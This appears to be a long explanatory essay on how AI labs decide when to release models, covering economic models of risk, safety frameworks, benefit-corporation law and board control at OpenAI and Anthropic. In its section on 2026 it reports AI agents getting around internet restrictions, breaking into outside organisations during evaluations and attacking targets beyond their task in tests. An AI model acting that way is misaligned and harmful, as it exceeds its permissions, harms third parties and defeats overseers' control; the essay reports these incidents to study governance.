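Delaying a model's release withholds whatever good it would have done, and some dangers may not appear until people use it. Economists who have modelled this trade-off reach very different conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors that switched cannot switch back. People grow more confident that the technology is safe with each year that passes without a disaster, whether or not anyone is using it. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage.

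In their numerical example, the chance that there will ever be a disaster starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and a sector that has switched to the new technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and a few years' delay matters less when the long-run gains are so large. Faster progress justifies slower adoption only where the damage would exceed what the technology produces.

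Companies in the model switch too early because they count only part of the damage. In one version, a company counts the square root of the damage, so if damage is four times the sector's output, the company acts as if it were only twice the output. With the slower rate of improvement, companies then complete the switch about a dozen years too soon.

The model assumes that people learn about a technology's danger even if nobody uses it, which is hard to accept for AI. Under the model's formula, no sector should adopt the slower-improving technology for the first 18 years, partly because it starts out no better than the old one. Yet the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to about 9% over those years, and it is hard to see what people would be learning from. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that early use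 might also teach something.

Arrow and Fisher's argument had the same limitation. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) noted that in their case, information about the land arrives over time whether or not anyone develops it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people discover harms only by using AI, and that discovery becomes more likely as more people use it.

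His model has two periods. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that harmful AI also does damage of 4, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. The best level of adoption in the first period is then:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning from use, adoption reversible | Learning from use, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
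| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, society expects to lose 0.4 in the first period by adopting AI everywhere. But AI has a 65% chance of proving harmless and bringing a benefit in the second period. That chance is worth 0.585 today, more than the expected loss, so adopting AI everywhere is worthwhile if society can reverse it. If adoption is irreversible, even people who expect AI to do more good than harm should adopt it only partially. Trying some AI to learn from it is still worthwhile for people who are moderately pessimistic.

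Gans also explains why tests may mislead. A laboratory can measure direct effects, but not how people adapt to them. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour for the worse once millions use it. Tests can also overstate harm. A trial in a school might find that AI makes assessment harder and discourages students, but end before students discover that it can tutor them individually.

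This is a good argument for releasing models whose likely harms are small and frequent, such as bad tutoring or clumsy fraud, and Gans mostly has such harms in mind. The argument does not help with the rare disaster in the earlier example. If the lab releases that model and nothing happens, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 10% to about 9.5%, because even a dangerous model usually causes no disaster. To learn much more from use, the lab would need near misses to occur and would have to recognise them.

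A limited release is the natural compromise between full release and no release. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. Selling a hosted model to a few hundred customers fits this advice fairly well, but publishing the weights doesn't, even if only a few people download them at first, because anyone who has the weights can share them.

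### How much danger is worth accepting?

Even perfect tests would not settle how much risk to accept in exchange for AI's benefits, which is a question of values. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines this question by supposing that AI either makes everyone much richer or kills everyone. In one version of the model, adopting AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. The largest risk worth accepting depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure by a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Above 1, well-being cannot rise past a certain level, however rich people become.

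| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If risk aversion is 2 or 3, longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than higher incomes do. In the last column, AI halves the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Both this gain and the danger are measured in years of life, so the gain does not lose its value as people get richer. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases can therefore accept a much larger risk than someone who expects only faster growth, and both can be reasoning soundly.

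In a simpler version, the danger continues for as long as people use the AI. With a risk aversion of 1 and a 1% risk of extinction per year of use, they should use it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start. Jones says both rates are "completely made up", and there is no available evidence about AI that people could use to distinguish 1% from 2%.

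Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out the value of waiting, which might give researchers time to reduce the danger. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would dispute. Still, it shows that when a lab makes a release decision alone, it makes one choice for people who would choose differently. Poor people might gain enough from growth to want the gamble, while richer or more cautious people would refuse it.

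### Who signs

Labs make release decisions under their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee of the non-profit parent can halt the release even if the model meets the company's thresholds.

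Anthropic's arrangement is less clear from outside. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the company's trust before going ahead. Stokel-Walker could not tell from the 2026 prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor he interviewed, did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

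At both companies, then, the executive who answers to investors for growth also helps judge whether the product is safe, or at least did under the last rules that specified who judges. An adviser who recommends against a release has to persuade that executive.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The four groups of criteria count equally towards the overall score. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked the results for consistency.

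| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

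The scores are low partly because of the standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop such practices. The last row is a fairer benchmark because it combines commitments that at least one of the twelve companies has already made. A company that copied them all would score three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough.

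None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on having a process to discover kinds of danger not already on its list, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their frameworks are therefore weakest where uncertainty is greatest. Many promises about major steps such as pausing are worded with phrases like "may consider", and it is often unclear who has a veto. Some companies also judge a model's danger relative to what competitors have already released. If they all do this, their standards can fall together without any company breaking its own rules.

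The study judged what the documents contain, which may differ from what the companies do. A lab that ignores its fine promises would score well, and a careful lab would score badly if it wrote little down. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although it had promised to share such results. An earlier draft of its framework set specific capability thresholds that Grok 4 exceeded in cyber tests, and the final version omitted those thresholds. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, before the company weakened its promise to pause. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third of the twelve.

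### What the labs held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In September, an agent in another training run got around a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a wider pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

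Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured evaluations, some as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. By the end of August, the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The companies lost research time during these pauses and probably left some computing power idle, but they could go on selling their existing models. Each company chose to pause, but only after an AI system had got past its limits and, in the July cases, entered other organisations' computers. The delay did little lasting damage because the harm was small, but a lab that waits for an incident before it acts would be no better prepared for one that nobody could undo.

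The worst of these incidents happened during evaluations, before any release, so testing can also harm people outside the lab. In the earlier example, testing is better for society unless the test has more than a 3.5% chance of setting off the disaster when the model is dangerous. That threshold is close to the 5% chance after a release, so testing remains the better choice unless it is very careless. Labs would still need to secure their test environments before they learn whether a model is dangerous.

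The release of GPT-6 Astra reflects better on the labs. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it confirmed this on 1 September. Two days later it began selling a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers kept access to the full capabilities. The threshold thus led OpenAI to restrict the model before wider release, even though some customers would have paid for those capabilities.

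The restriction depends on OpenAI keeping its filters working. British government testers ran the pre-release model in a simulation with the filters off, and it attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). Because OpenAI hosts the model, it can improve the filters or withdraw the product if they fail.

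OpenAI probably gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI was looking for new investors at the time, and Google kept releasing new models. No harm from GPT-6.1 Astra had been reported when OpenAI shelved it, although the earlier incidents had surely made the company more cautious.

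This is the best evidence from 2026 that a lab can restrain itself, but OpenAI had already seen bad test results. The lab in the example would have done the same even if it cared only about profit, because it expects to lose $10 billion by releasing a model it knows to be dangerous. The lab's interest and society's diverge earlier, when the model still looks safe and someone has to pay for another month of testing.

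## Changing the firm's purpose: benefit corporations and profit caps

Directors who had to consider outsiders as well as shareholders might pay for that extra month. Two kinds of company rule aim to encourage such decisions while leaving managers free to run the business. Benefit corporation status widens the interests directors must consider, and a profit cap limits how much investors can gain. OpenAI has tried both, while Anthropic has been a benefit corporation since it was founded.

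### The Delaware statute

Delaware, where most large American listed companies are incorporated, created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a good effect on some group other than shareholders. Artistic, medical and scientific effects all qualify, so an AI lab can easily meet this requirement.

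The board must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the stated benefit. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may also consider other people's interests, but only as far as this helps shareholders financially, as Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) explains.

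The law strongly protects directors when they strike this balance. They meet their duties to the company and its shareholders if a decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself make a director interested, so a founder with billions of dollars in the company can normally vote on a release as a disinterested director. If a director has no conflict of interest, failing to strike the balance is not bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise, so a company can exempt its directors from paying damages for it.

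At least every two years, the company must tell its shareholders what public-benefit objectives and measures of progress the board has chosen, and how well the company has done. Nobody outside the company has to check the results, and the company need not publish them unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they need at least 2% of the shares between them. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At the opening price on Anthropic's first day of trading, $2 million bought about 18,000 shares, or roughly a millionth of the company. OpenAI is not listed, so the 2% rule applies. According to the Future of Life Institute, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, so 2% was worth about $10 billion. If an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's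 computers, the hospital cannot sue under these rules, because directors do not owe the duty to balance interests to the outsiders affected. The hospital would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

### Two statements of purpose

Anthropic's stated benefit is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most human work, benefits everyone, "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". CNA quotes both.

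Anthropic's purpose clause describes an activity, so a board might have trouble reconciling a decision to stop developing AI altogether with the clause's wording. OpenAI's clause describes an outcome that someone else could bring about. The non-profit had earlier said that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that outcome, and its charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project in the late stages of AGI development and assist it instead. Neither purpose clause mentions speed or how much danger is acceptable, so a director could cite the benefit of humanity either to release a model quickly because it may cure diseases or to wait.

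The larger difference is that OpenAI's 2025 charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had sought this rule before they allowed the company's restructuring. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, balance all three interests on safety questions too.

### The ruling on sale price

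Delaware's judges had said almost nothing about PBC directors' duties until July 2026. That month, in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.*, Cook (2026) dismissed a claim by shareholders of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In early 2025 MPower was running out of cash. Two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its shares, offered $20 million of new financing in exchange for the right to turn about $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Full conversion would give the lenders about 85% of the company.

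A committee of three independent directors looked for better offers and then accepted the deal. Shareholders with more than half the stock had demanded a vote on it, and the chief executive had recommended one, but the company never held the vote. Holders of roughly 30% of the stock sued.

The shareholders' case relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware decision under which directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders. The judge, Nathan Cook, held that PBC directors cannot aim only for the best price, since the statute requires them to balance price against other interests. He dismissed the claim under the protection for informed and disinterested decisions. The shareholders had admitted that the committee was independent, and they complained about its search for a better price but not about how well it had informed itself on the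 students or the company's mission.

Cook did not decide whether courts should still examine such sales more strictly than ordinary business decisions. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) describes the possible test, under which courts would examine whether the directors' balancing was reasonable. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) warned clients that the form is "not a free pass" and advised boards to keep a clear record of the interests they considered. Gibson Dunn also cautioned against reading too much into the decision, because a higher court may disagree and the shareholders had conceded so much.

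Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that boards acting on good information and for rational reasons should have considerable flexibility. That flexibility could help a lab's directors turn down a rich but careless buyer. MPower's directors, however, accepted a deal that gave two lenders seven board seats and a veto over new shares, new debt and changes of management, and nobody had to prove that the deal was good for students. A benefit corporation that needs money urgently can lose control to its financiers like any other company.

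### A delay that costs billions

The earlier example of a further safety test shows how much a lab's legal form might change a release decision. On average, the test cost the lab's shareholders $2.6 billion, but society as a whole, including those shareholders, gained $17.5 billion, so everyone else gained $20.1 billion.

| Board | May it test first? | May it release at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware company | Yes, if it can claim a long-term gain for shareholders | Yes |
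| Public benefit corporation | Yes, for the sake of outsiders | Yes, if it gives their interests little weight |
| OpenAI, if it treats the release as a safety issue | Yes | Only if it believes that this serves the mission |

Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that directors of ordinary corporations can already put safety first if they can plausibly present this as good for shareholders in the long run, and that courts rarely question such judgments. In the example, though, that claim would be untrue, because the test would leave shareholders worse off even after counting what a disaster would cost the company. A PBC board can openly justify the test on safety grounds.

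Suppose the board counts each dollar of benefit to outsiders as w dollars to shareholders. It should test first if

20.1w > 2.6,

so w has to be above about 0.13. A board that valued outsiders' interests at 10 cents on the dollar would release the model at once, and could truthfully tell a court that it had balanced everything the statute lists. With w at 1, the board would choose what is best for society.

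OpenAI's safety rule excludes the shareholders' $2.6 billion from the comparison, so the directors should choose testing. But the rule applies only if they agree that a commercial launch is a safety issue. They might also argue that the mission needs the money, because a lab that falls behind will have no influence over how AGI turns out. People at several labs sincerely believe this, and it isn't absurd, but it lets the directors weigh profit again, as a means to the mission.

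An investor who sued over the delay would almost certainly lose, while one who sued over the release might do slightly better. A charity could buy $2 million of Anthropic's shares, ask for the company's internal records and sue if they showed that the directors had never looked at the safety tests. If the directors had looked and judged the danger small, the charity would have little chance of winning. In the example, a board that puts the chance of a dangerous model at 1% instead of 10% should release immediately, even if it cares about outsiders as much as shareholders. A judge is unlikely to find the 1% estimate beyond all sound judgment when experts disagree by more than the difference between those two figures.

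Investors do not seem to expect Anthropic's public benefit purpose to require many expensive sacrifices. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's legal form might lead some of them to discount the shares. Any discount was hard to notice in the opening price. Buyers may have thought that a reputation for caution would sell more subscriptions, in which case the benefit purpose costs them nothing until caution starts to reduce revenue. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor at Cornell, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly (quoted in Ortutay, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

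### How xAI gave up its purpose

A company can also give up benefit corporation status. xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation the next month, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". It dropped that status in May 2024. It still described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation when it sued OpenAI that November, and again in May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. The change became public in August 2025.

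A Delaware company would find it harder to do this unnoticed, at least if it is listed, because every notice of a shareholders' meeting must mention its PBC status. But switching to an ordinary company has become easier, because in 2020 Delaware stopped requiring a supermajority of shareholders to approve the change. Anthropic has added some protection of its own. Its directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the special shares that elect most of the board, according to KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

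### OpenAI's capped profit

OpenAI's earlier design limited investors' returns directly. Under the terms of the for-profit subsidiary it set up in March 2019, the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Later investors were to have lower caps, though OpenAI never made the full terms public. Any returns above the caps would go to the non-profit.

An investor who put in $10 million could thus receive up to $1 billion. If that bought 1% of the company, with no later dilution, the cap would have no effect until the company was worth $100 billion. At $50 billion, an early release that added $2 billion to the company's value would earn the investor $20 million, exactly as without a cap. Above $100 billion, the same increase would earn the investor nothing, so they would have no financial reason to press for the release. But the lab may have made many of its dangerous decisions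 by then.

Weiss points out that a cap can even make investors less patient. Suppose an investor's stake will be worth $900 million if the lab hurries. If the lab takes more care, the stake is equally likely to be worth $600 million or $1.6 billion. Without a cap, the investor prefers more care, because the stake is then worth $1.1 billion on average. A $1 billion cap lowers that average to $800 million, so the investor prefers to hurry.

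A cap discourages bets on a very large payoff, whether they are careful or reckless. For example, a reckless plan with a 10% chance of making the stake worth $10 billion, and a 90% chance of making it worthless, is worth $1 billion on average without a cap and only $100 million with one. The cap was probably a sensible response to OpenAI's original fear that investors might gamble with everyone's safety for a larger profit than any company had ever earned.

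A cap on returns from shares also does not limit what some investors earn from a lab in other ways. Large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to their technology or to find customers for their own products. A cap on Google's returns from its Anthropic shares, for instance, would not affect what Google earns by selling Anthropic computing power.

OpenAI dropped the caps in its 2025 restructuring. Altman told employees that the caps had suited a world in which one AGI project might dominate, but not one with many strong competitors. The need to raise money explains the decision at least as well. SoftBank, which led OpenAI's 2025 funding round, could cut its contribution if the company had not restructured by the end of the year. The caps were also unfamiliar to investors, and OpenAI needed a great deal of capital quickly. Later investors did have less to lose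 from a cap than the first ones, since few who bought in at a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars could hope to make 100 times their money.

The non-profit received a 26% stake in exchange, plus a right to more shares if the company's value passed a certain level. Whether this was a good bargain depends on how well OpenAI does. Let v be the total that the company will eventually be worth to all its owners, and C the sum of the investors' caps. Under the old design the non-profit would have received v − C, or nothing if v was smaller than C. With its 26% it receives 0.26v, leaving the extra shares aside. The old design pays more if

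v − C > 0.26v, or v > C/0.74.

If the caps totaled $500 billion, the non-profit would do better with its shares than under the caps as long as OpenAI was worth less than about $676 billion. At $2 trillion, its shares would be worth $520 billion, whereas the caps would have left it $1.5 trillion. The restructuring therefore leaves the non-profit with far less if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, which is the case its founders designed the cap for.

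### Giving away the gains

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020, an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above some share of world output. Investors' returns would be unaffected unless profits passed that threshold. For example, a company might promise 20% of annual profits above 1% of world output, which is roughly $1.1 trillion. If it made $2 trillion in profit, it would give away $180 billion. No lab is anywhere near that threshold, so signing would cost little now, which is much of the proposal's appeal.

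Anthropic and its founders have made promises that apply sooner. Ortutay reports that the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund and that the founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth. Anthropic was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so 5% would be about $100 billion, which could do a great deal of good. But both the fund and the causes the founders support gain when the share price rises. A founder who gives away 80% of each extra dollar also keeps 20 cents, so he still earns more by choosing the more profitable of two options.

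Giving can change decisions if the share is large enough. In the earlier race between two labs for a prize of 100, going fast raised a lab's chance of winning by 40 percentage points and its expected loss from a disaster by 18. If the winner has to give away a share t of the prize, going fast pays only while

40(1 − t) > 18,

which holds until t reaches 55%. The 20% in the windfall example would not slow either lab down. Even 80% might not, if the people running the lab valued the money they gave away as highly as the money they kept. A founder who wants to fund cures for diseases has, if anything, one more reason to win.

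### Permission without compulsion

In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) dismiss the benefit corporation almost entirely. They argue that it relies on statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure, which would do little to stop a company that claims to serve the public as a pretext for seeking profit. They called the form a "fig leaf" for OpenAI when the company was reportedly planning to abandon its non-profit structure. The non-profit was still in control after OpenAI restructured in 2025, so this criticism applies less to the current company than to the one they expected.

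A company may also lose its purpose without anyone using that purpose as a pretext. In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this process "amoral drift." Suppose a company with a million small shareholders spends money on safety, and its shares are worth $100. A buyer offers $102 a share and plans to cut the spending. Each shareholder might gladly give up the extra $2 to prevent the harm this would cause. But no single sale decides whether the buyer succeeds, so each can take the money and reason that the harm would have happened anyway. If they all sell, the buyer can cut the spending even though most of them would have voted to keep the company as it was.

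*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary shareholders cannot simply sell either lab to the highest bidder, but the note argued that both labs remain exposed to drift, because people who supply scarce talent and capital can push a lab towards profit without winning a vote, as long as they are able to leave. In November 2023, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to do so (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). A benefit purpose gives directors no means of keeping engineers who have other offers, or of funding computing power.

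Still, permission helps directors who already want to refuse something. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley who spoke to Ortutay, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing would have breached their duties to shareholders, even if they had thought him unfit to run a forum for public debate. As directors of a PBC, they could have weighed the effect on public debate against the price. Since the MPower ruling, directors of a PBC can do so with more confidence.

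Product delays are a weaker argument for the PBC form, since ordinary directors can usually defend them too. But a legal duty can influence a decision before anyone goes to court. When a safety adviser at an ordinary company asks to delay a product another month, the company's lawyers will ask how the delay helps shareholders. At a PBC, the adviser can answer that it protects other people, and at OpenAI, the directors are not supposed to consider shareholders at all. These duties help only if the directors want to listen, so it matters that mission bodies, not outside investors, choose most of the directors at both companies.

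## Giving a mission body control of the board

In most companies the shareholders choose the directors. A mission body is a non-profit or trust that makes some or all of these appointments instead, to protect the company's stated purpose. The people who run it should have no personal stake in the company's profits. Investors still own those profits, but they cannot vote out a board that has decided to earn less.

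### Four powers

A mission body can have several kinds of power over a company, and having one does not bring the others with it.

The power to appoint directors is broad but takes time to have an effect. A body that elects most of the board can eventually get the chief executive replaced, but it cannot order anyone to withhold a model at short notice. The power to block transactions such as mergers can keep the company away from a buyer who would cut its safety work, but it does not affect what the company sells. A body with the power to halt a release can act within hours, but only a power to limit investment takes effect before data centre bills build up.

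### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The non-profit controlled the subsidiary that sold ChatGPT, and the subsidiary's investors had no vote on his dismissal. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, did not have a seat on the board.

Altman returned four days later. More than 90% of employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Most of the directors who had removed Altman left the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

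People still disagree about why the board acted. In an independent review for a committee of the new board, the law firm WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concerns about AI safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a May 2026 paper by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, says that safety was apparently part of the reason.

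These explanations are related, because directors who do not work at a company depend on what its chief executive tells them. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said in 2024 that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If that is right, the board could not have overseen safety properly, whether or not any particular model had alarmed it.

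The directors had all the legal power they needed. They lost because the staff could leave and take much of the company's value with them, and another company had the money and computers to employ the staff. Their threat to leave would have been much weaker if nobody else had wanted several hundred AI researchers that weekend.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's leaders later proposed a restructuring that would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, whose law governs it, could have sued to stop this. In October 2025 they accepted a different plan, under which the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in control and received a 26% stake in the new benefit corporation. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

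The attorneys general attached several conditions, besides the rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety questions:

- The Foundation alone appoints and removes the directors of the commercial company.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases, belongs to the Foundation, not to the company. It can also demand changes to safety procedures.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the commercial board, but can attend its meetings and see its information on safety.
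- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, had to be people who did not sit on the commercial board.

Fried and Reiter add that the Foundation can veto major transactions. It therefore has three of the four powers. It has no explicit power to limit investment, so it can restrain spending on data centres only through the directors it appoints, or perhaps through its veto if a deal is large enough.

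The old board could also have halted a release, since it controlled the whole company. But in 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, which gave the staff a reason to revolt. Few engineers would resign because a committee delayed one model for a month without dismissing anyone. This narrower power may be easier to use, provided the committee's members are independent enough to want to use it.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they would have to vote to remove themselves if the Foundation decided to remove that board. When Fried and Reiter wrote, the only director who didn't sit on both was the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, shortly before the one-year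 deadline, and attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

The safety committee had the same problem in the autumn of 2025. Three of its four members also sat on the commercial board, so Kolter needed at least two of them for a majority to halt a release. They would have had to act on the Foundation's behalf to stop a product whose launch they were overseeing as company directors.

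The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI. Its directors may own no shares, but the Foundation holds a 26% stake, so each $100 billion added to OpenAI's value gives it $26 billion more to spend on good causes. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did, but that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Outsiders will struggle to tell whether that has happened, since OpenAI does not have to publish much about how it governs itself.

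The conditions could also change. Fortune's (2026) coverage of Fried and Reiter's paper includes a warning that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. The two officials could refuse, but they are elected politicians, and OpenAI could hint that it might leave California despite its promise to stay.

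### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave this role to a trust with five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic, so the trust, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, has no stake in the profits. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, whose only important right is to elect directors. At first the trust could elect one of five directors. Its share rose in stages, and it now has the right to elect four of seven.

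*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the arrangement, describes how the trust works. The company chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Each trustee serves a one-year term, so that colleagues regularly reconsider whether to keep them. A trustee who makes trouble may therefore be replaced, even if the trouble was warranted. The trustees receive advance notice of certain important board decisions. They can also ask the company for information, which it may refuse to give on some grounds, such as customer confidentiality.

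An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's trust serves a purpose instead, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue. The trust agreement lets the company enforce it, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, so the trust answers mostly to the company it supervises and that company's investors. OpenAI's Foundation is a charity, so an attorney general can take it to court on the public's behalf.

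Four of the five trustees were in place when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
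- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October

They are distinguished people, but none of them made a career in AI safety. Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, did, but he left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Such a body might be able to catch a dishonest executive. It is less clear that a health administrator and an economist would know when the company's safety tests had missed something, although they could choose directors who would.

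The trust's majority on the board is also less solid than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three directors elected by the trust as of 7 October 2026: Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was vacant. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, elected by common shareholders, and an investors' representative. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so he could decide the matter if the board split three to three. The trust would have a majority only if it filled its fourth seat.

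Even with all four directors in place, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out, but can only elect directors who might. It also does not set the company's strategy, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Four directors could stop a release or refuse to rent another data centre, but as directors of a benefit corporation they would still have to weigh shareholders' interests. The trust could replace them if it disliked the result.

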